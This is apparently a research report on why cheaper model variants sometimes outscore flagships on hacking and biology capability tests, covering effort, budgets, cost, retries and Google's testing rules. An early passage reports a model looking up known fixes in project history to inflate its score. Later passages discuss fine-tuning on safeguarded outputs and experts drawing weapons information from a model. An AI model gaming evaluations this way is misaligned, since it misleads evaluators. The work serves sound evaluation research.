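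When a model scores higher at higher effort, part of the gain can come from cheating. Some of the software tasks had the correct fix in the project's history. Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol's score at the highest effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. So a tester should check how a model solved the extra tasks before concluding that it needed more time.

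More thinking can also lead a model to act less. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested how well agents work with others. Higher effort raised the scores of five of six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points but lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 3.7. On 28 tasks that required noticing a problem nobody had assigned, Kimi's pass rate fell from 52% to 27%. At high effort, it wrote 26% more tokens per run but used its tools 54 times instead of 89, so it read less of the shared files where the problem was. A flagship could fail similarly on a hacking test if it planned at length and explored too little of the network.

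It is harder to show that long reasoning makes models worse at a task in general. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) constructed tasks on which accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer, because standard arithmetic benchmarks showed no such decline. It also tested tasks on which larger models are known to do worse, and longer reasoning did little harm there. Overthinking is therefore not a likely explanation for a flagship scoring below its smaller variant, unless the logs contain evidence of it.

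### Comparing the two models at several limits

The best check is to run both models at several token limits and plot each one's score against the limit. For example, a flagship might solve 10% of tasks with 500,000 tokens and gain 6 points with each doubling, while its smaller variant starts at 18% and gains 3 points.

| Token budget | Flagship | Smaller variant |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 10% | 18% |
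| 2.5 million | 24% | 25% |
| 10 million | 36% | 31% |
| 50 million | 50% | 38% |

The curves cross at about 3.2 million tokens. A tester using AISI's older budget of 2.5 million would report a small reversal, and one using 50 million would report a 12-point lead for the flagship. Both results would be correct for their budgets. The larger budget matters more for judging what a well-funded attacker could do, but the smaller one shows what the models offer someone with fewer resources.

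The tester can get results for every limit from one set of runs by giving both models a generous budget, recording when each run succeeds, and counting the successes that came before each smaller limit. McFadyen and colleagues draw their curves this way. The method works only if the models aren't told their budget, since being told of a tight limit may change how a model works. If the models were told their limit in the original test, the tester should repeat the runs at each limit.

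Evaluators can use the same logs to plot score against turns, tokens written and minutes. If the smaller variant leads when score is plotted against minutes but not against tokens, it is probably ahead because it is faster. If it leads only when score is plotted against turns, it is probably doing more in each turn.

A curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to skill. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a cap on turns or a timeout can produce a false plateau by preventing the model from using its full token budget. Early stopping has the same effect. If the flagship's curve is flat because the model quit most of its runs, the tester should add the prompt to continue for both models and plot the curves again. If either curve is still rising at the largest limit, the comparison is inconclusive.

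These checks are not very expensive by AI developers' standards. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, repeating OpenAI's 30 unaided runs on each of five scenarios with both GPT-5 models would cost about $3,000. If mini still led at every token limit after the flagship had received the same prompts to continue, the flagship's shorter runs would not explain mini's lead.

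## Comparing models at equal cost

Testers usually give a flagship and its smaller variant the same number of attempts. But the smaller variant costs less per attempt, so someone with a fixed budget can run it more times.

Price can't explain the GPT-5 reversal, because the mini model scored higher than the flagship when both had the same number of runs. The bigger concern is that a smaller variant could score far enough below the flagship in a system card to seem safe, yet be the better choice for an attacker with little money.

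### Twenty cheap runs against one expensive run

Suppose a flagship solves a task 30% of the time at $20 a run, and its smaller variant solves it 8% of the time at $1 a run. For $20, an attacker can buy one flagship run or 20 small ones. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.08)^20 = 0.81

For the same money, the smaller variant has an 81% chance of solving the task and the flagship has a 30% chance. The smaller variant's chance passes the flagship's after five runs, which cost $5. Even if the smaller variant solved the task on only 1.8% of runs, its chance of success over 20 runs would match that of one flagship run.

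Irregular has proposed a simpler measure, cost per success, which divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. Here it is about $67 for the flagship and $12.50 for the smaller variant. Cost per success also depends on how long each run may last. When AISI and Irregular plotted it for difficult hacking tasks, it was high under tight limits because few runs succeeded. It fell as the limits rose, then climbed again as more money went to runs that had already gone wrong. A fair comparison would use the limit that gives each model its lowest cost per success.

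### When more runs don't help

The 81% figure assumes that the smaller variant has an 8% chance of success on every run of every task. A model can also average 8% by always solving a few tasks and never solving the rest. The table shows three ways to score 8% on a test of 100 tasks.

| How the smaller variant scores 8% | Solved with 1 run each | Solved with 20 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 8% chance on every task | 8% | 81% |
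| Always solves 4 tasks, solves 20 others one time in five, never solves 76 | 8% | 24% |
| Always solves 8 tasks, never solves 92 | 8% | 8% |

If the flagship solves 30% of the tasks with one run each, it beats the smaller variant at equal cost in the last two cases. In all three cases, one pass through the test costs $100 and produces eight successes, so the average cost per success is the same. A tester needs the results for each task to tell the cases apart.

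*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) reports such results for 250 tasks that require an agent to find and repair security flaws in real software. Each model made four attempts at each task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 57.6% of its attempts. It solved 73.6% of the tasks at least once, compared with the 97% expected if every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent. Flash solved 92 tasks on every attempt, 92 on some attempts, and 66 on none.

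GPT-6 Astra was more consistent. It passed 138 tasks every time, 44 sometimes and 68 never. Retries therefore helped it less, raising its score from 64.2% with one attempt to 72.8% with four. An attempt cost $3.87 with Astra and $0.04 with Flash, so four attempts with Flash cost $0.16 and solved more tasks than one with Astra. However, the two models come from different developers, and the benchmark counts declined requests as failures, which may have lowered Astra's score.

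A cheap model can get stuck on a long attack no matter how many runs it gets. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so one Opus run costs as much as 71 V4-Pro runs. But V4-Pro made less progress on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already behind the best models when it came out. If V4-Pro stalls at the same step every time, 71 runs will get no further than one. On shorter tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus $12.50, so V4-Pro's low price is an advantage on tasks it can already do.

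### Why retries are worth more in hacking than in biology

Extra attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a small Llama 3 model by having it answer the same maths problems thousands of times. With 100 answers per problem, at least one was right on 82.9% of the problems, and with 10,000 answers this rose to 98.4%. But when a majority vote or a scoring model had to choose one answer, the best improvement from going from 100 answers to 10,000 was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

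An attacker can usually tell whether an exploit worked, because it either gives control of the machine or it doesn't. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore call offensive success "self-certifying". An attacker can also often practise on a private copy of the target's software, where a failed attempt costs only the price of the run. A defender has a harder time telling whether a patch worked, because it can block one attack and leave others open. A defender with four patches from Flash wouldn't have the benchmark's hidden checks to show which was sound.

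Retries are riskier against a live network, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. In the $20 example, suppose each failed run has a 20% chance of locking the attacker out permanently. Twenty runs of the smaller variant would then have only a 30% chance of at least one success, the same as one flagship run.

*StealthBench* (2026) counts an attack as a success only if it works and a panel of three AI judges finds it stealthy enough. The stealth requirement raised the cost per success by a factor of 1.7 for GLM 5.2 and 1.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM was still much cheaper, at $0.54 per stealthy success against $2.05 for Sol. However, these figures treat each run separately, and on a real network one careless attempt could ruin the next.

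Finding out whether a laboratory protocol works means testing it in a laboratory. If a small model gets a protocol right 8% of the time, a novice who collects 20 protocols and can't tell which are right still has only an 8% chance with whichever one they try. If each attempt took three weeks, the first success would take about 38 weeks on average with the small model and ten with a flagship that is right 30% of the time, so the price of the model would hardly matter. An expert could rule out some of the bad protocols by reading them, but an expert also needs less help from a model.

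AI research falls somewhere in between. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. A training run takes less than two minutes, so agents can check an idea fairly quickly, but the timings are noisy. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both appeared to make progress, but all of it disappeared when METR retested their final programs. The apparent progress came from lucky measurements, and a cheap model with more attempts would get more of them.

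In most of METR's runs, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. If they account for 80%, even a free model would allow only 1.25 times as many runs for the same money. A second run may also add little. According to METR, an agent that can make only certain kinds of improvement soon runs out of them, so doubling the spending doesn't double the gain.

### Results at equal cost

By 2024, researchers had found that small models could outscore larger ones on a fixed budget. Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct five attempts at each of 300 real software problems. It solved 29.6% of them for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51 with one attempt at each.

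A 2024 paper compared two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using the same amount of computation for each. The smaller model solved more problems in three maths sets, but the larger one was almost always more efficient at competitive programming. *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, also from 2024, found that a smaller model can solve more reasoning problems than a larger one on the same computing budget.

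*The Larger the Better?* (Hassid, Remez and colleagues, 2024) tested four sizes of Code Llama, a family of programming models. One answer from the 70-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as ten from the 7-billion one. At equal computation, the two smaller models beat the two larger ones by up to 15% on simple programming tasks. On harder tasks, the smallest model fell slightly behind as computation increased, probably because it rarely produced a correct answer at all. The 13-billion model still matched or beat the largest at most levels of computation. These results relied on tests to identify the correct program. Without them, one answer from a larger model was better than the best-ranked answer from the smallest.

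The most direct evidence on hacking comes from *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), which gave models three runs at each of 39 capture-the-flag challenges and stopped any run that went over a spending cap. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 76.1% with a cap of $0.80, while the larger v4 Pro solved 43.9% with a cap of $0.75. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01 even if each challenge counts only once). Pro also cost more than three times as much per solved challenge.

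Flash made an average of 96 tool calls per run and Pro made 21, so Flash could make many more mistakes before reaching its spending cap. This doesn't show that Flash is better at hacking, because Kassianik and colleagues never ran Pro on these challenges with a higher cap. Flash reached 86.4% when they raised its cap to $2.10, and Pro might have improved as much or more.

On a defensive test, in which models investigated past attacks using security logs, Pro scored 77.8% and Flash 73.0% with the same $2.10 cap. Doubling Flash's cap raised its score by less than a point, so extra spending helped far less than it did on the hacking challenges.

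The GPT-5.6 results from the same study show how refusals can distort a cost comparison. With a $2.10 cap, Luna solved 79.5% of the hacking challenges, Terra 65.8% and the flagship, Sol, 9.4%. Sol refused 106 of its 117 runs. Refused runs cost almost nothing, so Sol also had the lowest cost per solve in the study, at $0.42. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2%, Terra 85.5% and Luna 72.6%. Refusals are the obvious explanation for the first ranking, though other things may have changed between the two sets of runs.

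XBOW, which sells security testing, compared models from different developers between January and July 2026 for its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report* (2026). In *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026), XBOW's head of AI, Albert Ziegler, says cheaper models can be given more time, and then "they come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". Ziegler says this didn't work six months earlier because an open model would get lost on a long, complex task. The low price became useful only once the models could sometimes finish such tasks.

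The best model in XBOW's tests depended on the budget. The company has its agents attack real open-source applications with known flaws, mostly without access to the source code. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* ranks a GLM model first at around $1, although Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the strongest overall. XBOW's *Grok 4.5 Poised To Take Over the Middle* ranks Grok 4.5 first across the broad middle of the price range. XBOW has a commercial interest in saying that hacking is getting cheaper, but its finding fits the results from Kassianik and colleagues.

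*Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a small security model that Google's CodeMender agent can call up to five times before it writes a single report. With five calls, the agent was competitive with much larger models on CyberGym, a test built from hundreds of real software flaws. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Google took the rival scores from other developers' own reports, and the scores may reflect different spending and numbers of attempts.

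Google also tested each model with a fixed number of calls. Flash Cyber found 55 distinct flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, compared with 47 for the ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. Flash Cyber kept finding new flaws with more calls. This matters for cost because, as Popa and Flynn point out, weaker models can find the same flaw repeatedly, which wastes the extra calls.

Spending more per run doesn't always make the same model perform better. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a Deep Think mode, which uses more computation to reason before it answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that on hacking tests the model did "considerably worse" with Deep Think once Google accounted for the cost. The results showed no sign of higher capability even with a lot of computation. The card gives results for the other four risk areas only with Deep Think on, so readers can't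 tell whether the cheaper mode would have done as well.

### Which comparison answers which question

| What the tester holds equal | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Number of runs | Which model is more likely to succeed on a given attempt? |
| Tokens | Which model gets further with the same amount of reading and writing? |
| Money | Which model would someone with a fixed budget choose? |
| Nothing (each model gets as much as it can use) | What is the most that each model can do? |

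The two models in the $20 example rank differently depending on the comparison. With one run each, the flagship leads by 30% to 8%. With $20 each, the smaller variant leads by 81% to 30%. With 20 runs each, the flagship leads again, by 99.9% to 81%, but its runs cost $400.

Comparing models over the same number of runs is best when something other than the model limits the number of attempts, such as laboratory time in biology or the risk of detection on a guarded network. Giving models equal numbers of tokens helps separate skill from budget, and McFadyen and colleagues recommend controlling for the range of computation when comparing generations of models. But token counts are a poor guide to cost, since 100 million tokens cost 71 times as much with Opus 4.5 as with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

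Models should be compared at equal cost when the test is hacking that an attacker can rehearse in private. But the results go out of date quickly as prices change, and they depend on the service that runs the model. XBOW left Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 out of its cost chart because the preview service rarely reused text it had already processed, which made the model unusually expensive. Cost per success can also favour a model that does only the easier work. Hy4 Flash has the lowest cost per solve on BB Arena, at $1.24, but it solved 9 labs, compared with 22 for the leader.

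To test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, the tester should give it as many runs and tokens as it can use, because a well-funded attacker won't stop at $20. If the smaller variant leads only when both models have the same budget, the flagship is still more capable, but more people can afford the attack than the flagship's price would suggest. If the smaller variant still leads without a budget limit, its lower price doesn't explain the lead.

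## Checking whether the smaller model is more skilled

Only one reversal on record, gpt-5-thinking-mini's lead over its flagship on the cyber range with hints, is probably more than chance. OpenAI thinks shorter runs held the flagship back, but it has published no test of this. If mini still led when both models' runs were equally long, it would have to be better at some part of the task. That is possible, because models in the same family can differ in their training as well as their size.

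### Newer training and better teachers

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports that the cheap Gemini 3 Flash significantly outperforms Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older flagship, on a range of benchmarks. Google DeepMind still considers 3 Flash less capable than 3 Pro, the flagship of its own generation. But developers don't always update a whole family at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) reports that the model's knowledge of some subjects runs to March 2026, while the Gemini 3 family's knowledge otherwise stops at January 2025. A Flash model can therefore have newer training than the Pro model a tester compares it with.

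One estimate of what a delay is worth comes from the "Densing Law", a trend that Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, describes. The capability that developers get from each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If that holds within a family, a model released t months after the flagship can match it with

2^(t / 3.5)

times fewer parameters. Six months would make up for a flagship 3.3 times as large, and a year for one nearly 11 times as large. This may be too generous. Li's own example is a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion one from 2023, a tenfold difference over about three years.

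Newness is a poor explanation for the GPT-5 result because OpenAI released the two models together. Mini could still have had a better teacher or learned more from its teacher. A student model isn't limited to its teacher's level. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the outcomes of ordinary chemical reactions by imitating a teacher's written reasoning, and a strong student surpassed the teacher through distillation alone. A small student also became a capable predictor, but it readily gave up correct answers when someone disputed them.

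### More practice with tools

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini beat earlier reasoning models at capture-the-flag. OpenAI attributed this to better tool use and better use of long runs, and didn't mention greater knowledge of security.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models OpenAI released in August 2025. Most of the model's hacking failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, gave up on promising approaches too soon, and underused the hints on the cyber range.

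A smaller variant with better working habits could therefore outscore a flagship with more security knowledge. That would fit the GPT-5 result, where mini's lead grew from one scenario to two when hints gave both models a rough plan. But OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning either model had, so this explanation is a guess.

Reinforcement learning can improve one kind of skill while leaving another about the same. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a small security model before and after this stage of training. The model's scores rose by 5.8 and 9.7 points on two tests that require analysing security threats. On two tests of security knowledge, one score fell by 2.4 points and the other rose by 0.5.

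Practice at programming alone doesn't seem to be enough to teach a model to hack, so a small model's good programming score is weak evidence that it can. *CyberGym* (2025) tested three 32-billion-parameter models that did well on real software problems, and none succeeded on more than 2% of its security tasks. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) also found that models trained for software engineering did poorly at capture-the-flag challenges, and suggests that hacking needs deeper exploration and familiarity with specialised tools.

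### Why facts need more parameters than skills do

Better training can fit more reasoning skill into a small model, but it does much less to increase the number of facts the model knows. Li's explanation is that a model can work out a sum, but it has to store the year a university was founded. If the plausible range is 500 years, storing the exact year takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits. Li cites estimates that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so its size limits how many facts it can hold.

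To test this, Li asked 93 open models about 1,300 factual questions, many of them obscure. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of parameter count (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect fit). At a given size, newer models did no better than older ones. The R² somewhat overstates the fit because Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) found the same trend with a looser fit (R² = 0.79) in 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

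OpenAI's two gpt-oss models make a useful comparison because they had similar training. These scores from the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* are all at high reasoning effort or, for the two tests of short factual questions, without web access:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| PersonQA (facts about people) | 29.8% | 15.5% |
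| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 80.1% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 62.4% | 60.7% |
| AIME 2025, with tools (competition maths) | 97.9% | 98.7% |
| Aider Polyglot (editing code) | 44.4% | 34.2% |
| Tau-Bench Retail (customer service with tools) | 67.8% | 54.8% |

The smaller model is close behind on real software problems and slightly ahead in maths, where both are near the maximum. But it gets fewer than half as many questions right on SimpleQA. o3 and o4-mini differ in a similar way, by 29 points on SimpleQA but only five on code changes by OpenAI's staff.

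The models' design may explain part of this. Both gpt-oss models use only some of their parameters for each token. The larger one has 5.6 times as many parameters in total but uses only 1.4 times as many per token. Li found that the total predicts factual knowledge better than the number used per token, so much of the larger model's extra size may go toward storing facts.

The contrast between knowledge and procedure is a tendency, and the last two rows of the table are large exceptions. Editing code and using customer-service tools are practical skills, yet the larger model leads by 10 and 13 points.

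A model can also store a fact but fail to recall it, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) measures this separately from failure to store the fact. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had failed to store fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors. The strongest models in the study couldn't directly recall 26% to 34% of the facts, and thinking first cut this to 11% or 12%. So a smaller variant that thinks for longer might recall facts that a flagship misses.

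### Where reversals should appear

If size matters most for stored facts, reversals should be more common in hacking and coding tasks than in virology questions that a model answers from memory. During a practical task, a model can often get a missing fact from its surroundings. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) had o4-mini write code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA. The model's most common mistakes were wrong equipment names and wrong commands. It consistently corrected them after seeing the error message once, and all three experiments worked.

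Published virology scores mostly fit the prediction. GPT-5.6 Sol beat both of its smaller variants on OpenAI's 350 virology questions. In OpenAI's comparison with the gpt-oss models, o3 scored highest on an earlier virology test and on three other tests of practical biology.

The Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio helped develop, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on it, the highest of any model SecureBio had tested by April 2026. Few published results on this test compare a flagship with its own smaller variant. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) provides the closest evidence. Code World Model, which Meta built for programming, did no better than similar open models on the text-only questions, so its skill at coding evidently gave it no advantage in virology.

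Web access can weaken the link between a model's size and its score. With extra biology training and a browser, gpt-oss-120b scored about as well as o3 on average across four SecureBio tests, including the virology one. But models also differ in how skilled they are at looking things up. On OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test, browsing raised o3's score by 7 points but didn't raise o4-mini's.

OpenAI's wider record doesn't confirm the prediction. Of the 27 comparisons counted earlier, two of the six in biology are reversals (33%), compared with four of the other 21 (19%). The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.6), and both biology reversals come from the saturated tacit-knowledge test. The one reversal that is probably real is in hacking, as predicted, but one case isn't enough to establish a pattern.

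The robot task, which Liu and colleagues scored in simulation, may be another case where the cheaper model is more skilled. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks in all ten runs, while the flagship, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.90 with a standard error of 0.03. Neither model refused, and both ran at maximum effort. Models complete this biology task by writing code, so the result fits the prediction. But this is only one task, and among the older Claude models in the study, Opus 4 outscored Sonnet 4 on it, 0.93 to 0.51.

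Even in security, the larger model usually scores higher. On *DefenderBench* (2025), a set of mostly defensive tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 63.9, its mini version 58.9 and its nano version 47.5. *Cyber-Zero* also found that capture-the-flag scores rose consistently with size. In *CyberGym*, however, the models together solved 27.2% of the tasks, with little overlap between models. If a flagship and its smaller variant also solve largely different tasks, the choice of tasks could determine which scores higher.

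### Small models trained for one field

A developer can also train a small model specifically for security work. Google did this with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, which it fine-tuned from 3.5 Flash to find, confirm and repair software flaws. Google's Big Sleep team built a test from serious, hard-to-find flaws in complex software such as Chrome and Safari. Popa and Flynn report that Flash Cyber significantly outperformed both 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash on this test.

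The specialised training therefore helped more than one update to the general model did. The comparison doesn't show that Flash Cyber would beat Google's flagship, because it covers only Flash models. Google also ran Flash Cyber without safety guardrails and doesn't say whether it removed them from the other two models.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) compares specialised models with much larger general ones. Its 20-billion-parameter CyberPal 2.0 model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 at threat-investigation tasks such as matching a reported vulnerability to the type of weakness behind it. A 4-billion-parameter version came second. These are narrow defensive tasks, so the results are weak evidence of whether either model could carry out an attack.

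Training models specifically for cyberattacks has had mixed results. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b on 264 capture-the-flag challenges to see how dangerous someone could make it. Its score on professional-level challenges rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and it still solved no cyber range scenario without hints. But *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model on 486 recorded runs raised its capture-the-flag score from 22.0% to 31.9%.

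The difference probably comes from what the models could already do. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised by their small gain, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively to work with tools. The CTF-Dojo study found that larger models gained more from the same training. So if a developer gives both models in a family the same security training, the flagship's lead should grow. For specialisation to cause a reversal, the smaller model would generally need training that the flagship didn't get.

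### Tasks on which larger models do worse

On some tasks, accuracy falls as models get larger, a pattern called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected examples, and McKenzie and colleagues published the results in 2023. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one called hindsight neglect. The model has to say whether a bet was worth taking, judging by its expected value:

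expected value = (chance of winning × amount won) − (chance of losing × amount lost)

A bet with a 90% chance of winning $100 and a 10% chance of losing $50 has an expected value of $85, so it was worth taking even if the player lost. The prompt first gives examples with correct answers, but in all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost. Small models answered the final question more or less at random. Larger ones did worse than chance, apparently because they had learned from the examples to judge a bet by its result.

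Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tested larger models on the prize's 11 tasks and found that accuracy on six of them fell as the models got larger, then rose again. A flagship that does worse than its smaller variant on such a task may not be large enough yet.

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which small models averaged 66.1% and large ones 41.5%. The gap is partly due to selection, since these are the problems on which small models did better. But the order changed when the models had to answer briefly. A tester can check for this effect by asking both models for shorter answers.

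*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compared smaller and larger models that interpret images. The larger model was ahead in 74.8% of comparisons, and most of the exceptions involved visual perception, spatial reasoning across several images, or particular science and maths topics. The study then had both models reason step by step in 375 cases where the smaller one had led. The typical lead disappeared, and the larger model moved ahead in 101 cases, but the smaller one kept a clear lead in 96. Some of the change would be expected in any retest, because the cases were chosen for the smaller model's lead, and some came from the smaller models getting worse.

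None of this work tested hacking or weapons skills. Larger models generally do better on security tasks, so when a smaller model outscores a flagship, a difference in training is a more likely explanation than inverse scaling. Inverse scaling becomes more plausible if the flagship keeps making the same mistake, such as following a misleading example or misreading a screenshot.

### Which skills a student learns from its teacher

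Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, could help a small model catch up at dangerous tasks, but the few controlled studies suggest that it transfers skills unevenly. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), it closed 24.7% of the gap in hazardous chemistry for an 8-billion-parameter model and 38.8% for a 70-billion-parameter model.

Hacking skill was harder to pass on in the gpt-oss study. Wallace and colleagues had a precursor of o3 attempt capture-the-flag challenges, then trained gpt-oss-120b on only the successful runs. The training didn't improve gpt-oss-120b's scores, and having gpt-oss reword the runs in its own style first didn't help either. Since gpt-oss had already had so much training with tools, a model with less of that training might have improved more.

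Knowledge of a particular test can pass to a student much more easily. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) trained teachers on benchmark questions and then trained students on the teachers' answers to unrelated tasks. Every student improved on GPQA, the set of advanced science questions, even when the teacher's output was only sequences of numbers. One small Gemma model rose from 29.3% to 35.9%. A gain of that size could be luck for a single student, but luck is less likely when all of them improve.

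A smaller variant could therefore benefit from a leaked test it never saw. If its teacher was the flagship, the flagship would have the same advantage, so the leak alone shouldn't put the smaller variant ahead. But the teacher may have been another model, and outsiders usually don't know which.

### Running both models on new tasks

The best check is to give both models new tasks similar to those in the original test. For a cyber range, that means new networks that require similar attacks and have no published solutions. If the tester builds them from known software flaws, those flaws should have become public after both models' training cutoffs. A flaw from late 2025 might be missing from an older Gemini 3 model's training data but present in Gemini 3.8 Flash's. It may also have been in the training data of their teacher models, so tasks written specially for the test are safer.

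The tester should choose the tasks before seeing any results and run the models in the same harness, with the same generous limits and the same prompts to continue. The test needs at least six new tasks, because one model could win five out of five by chance.

Both models also need helpful-only versions, tested alongside the normal ones in case the extra training damaged their skills. Leaving refused questions out of the score is a poor substitute. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about human pathogens. It outscored GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered, but those may have been easier than the rest.

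If the smaller model still leads, the tester can help explain why by running both models again with the same notes, which contain the facts they need but no plan for the task. If the lead disappears, it probably came from facts the flagship lacked, perhaps because the smaller model was trained more recently. If the lead remains, the smaller model is probably better at carrying out the work, and the tester should treat it as more capable at that kind of task.

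## What developers and laws require for smaller models

Investigating a reversal requires results for both models, but many smaller variants have none. Developers often test only the flagship, reasoning that if it is safe, a weaker model from the same family must be too. They differ in when they use this reasoning to skip tests, and Google's practice has changed considerably since 2025. The main laws on advanced AI put some limits on this practice but leave most of the choice of tests to the developer.

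### Google's Flash models

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promises one detailed technical report per model family. Fortune quotes a Google spokesperson saying the same. It also quotes Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, who responded that Google might stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity. He warned that these versions can behave very differently from the original model.

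Google has since published a card for each main Flash model, and each card identifies the model whose dangerous capabilities Google assessed:

| Flash model | Released | Assessment Google relied on | Extra tests of the Flash model that the card mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hacking |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hacking |
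| Gemini 3.7 Flash | August 2026 | Its own | Not applicable |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | None |

Google released Gemini 3 Flash based on Gemini 3 Pro's results. Google DeepMind had found that Pro reached no critical capability level, and it reasoned that Flash was unlikely to reach one because it was less capable than Pro. Pro had already crossed the alert threshold for hacking, but the model card mentions no hacking test of Flash itself.

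Google set out a more detailed rule in the April 2026 version of its framework. A new frontier model gets a full assessment before its first release outside the company, although Google may skip this for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the increase could undermine its case that the risks are acceptable.

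Google decides whether a version is materially more capable by looking at where it came from, its size, the kinds of input it takes and its scores on general benchmarks. It may also run some of its automated risk tests. Google "may" make this preliminary comparison for models that are not on the frontier, so the rule doesn't require it to run a dangerous-capability test on a small model.

Google compares a new version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the last one it released. Otherwise, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without triggering a new assessment.

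With 3.5 Flash, Google no longer argued that the cheaper model was less capable. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026), the model "excels at agents and coding" but shows no material increase over 3.1 Pro in the areas the framework covers. Because earlier Gemini 3 models had reached the alert threshold for hacking, Google ran extra hacking tests and found 3.5 Flash below the critical level. The card does not give their scores.

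Google used the same reasoning for 3.6 Flash in July, though it was harder to reconcile with the model's other results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) describes 3.1 Pro as the most generally capable model at the time, yet reports higher scores for 3.6 Flash on all ten benchmarks it lists for both models. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, 3.6 Flash scored 49% and 3.1 Pro scored 12%. On MLE-Bench, the set of machine-learning competitions, they scored 63.9% and 42.6%.

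Google chose these benchmarks to present a new product, and most of them have little to do with dangerous capabilities. A model can improve greatly at office work without getting better at biology. MLE-Bench is more relevant, because OpenAI has used it to test for AI research skills. Google reported extra tests only for hacking, so the public evidence on AI research is Google's statement that there was no material increase.

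A month later, Google gave 3.7 Flash a full assessment. Google didn't explain why in the card, but based on the framework, it probably thought the model had improved enough to need one. 3.7 Flash scored 65.3% on DeepSWE, up from 3.6 Flash's 48.6%, and 30.4% on a test of automating business tasks, up from 17.0%.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that 3.7 Flash reached two alert thresholds in the assessment. One was for hacking, on which Google gives no further detail. The other was for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts sought the model's help with two attack scenarios, and some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both. Google still placed the model below the critical level because the average results were modest and experts had to steer the model to get certain details.

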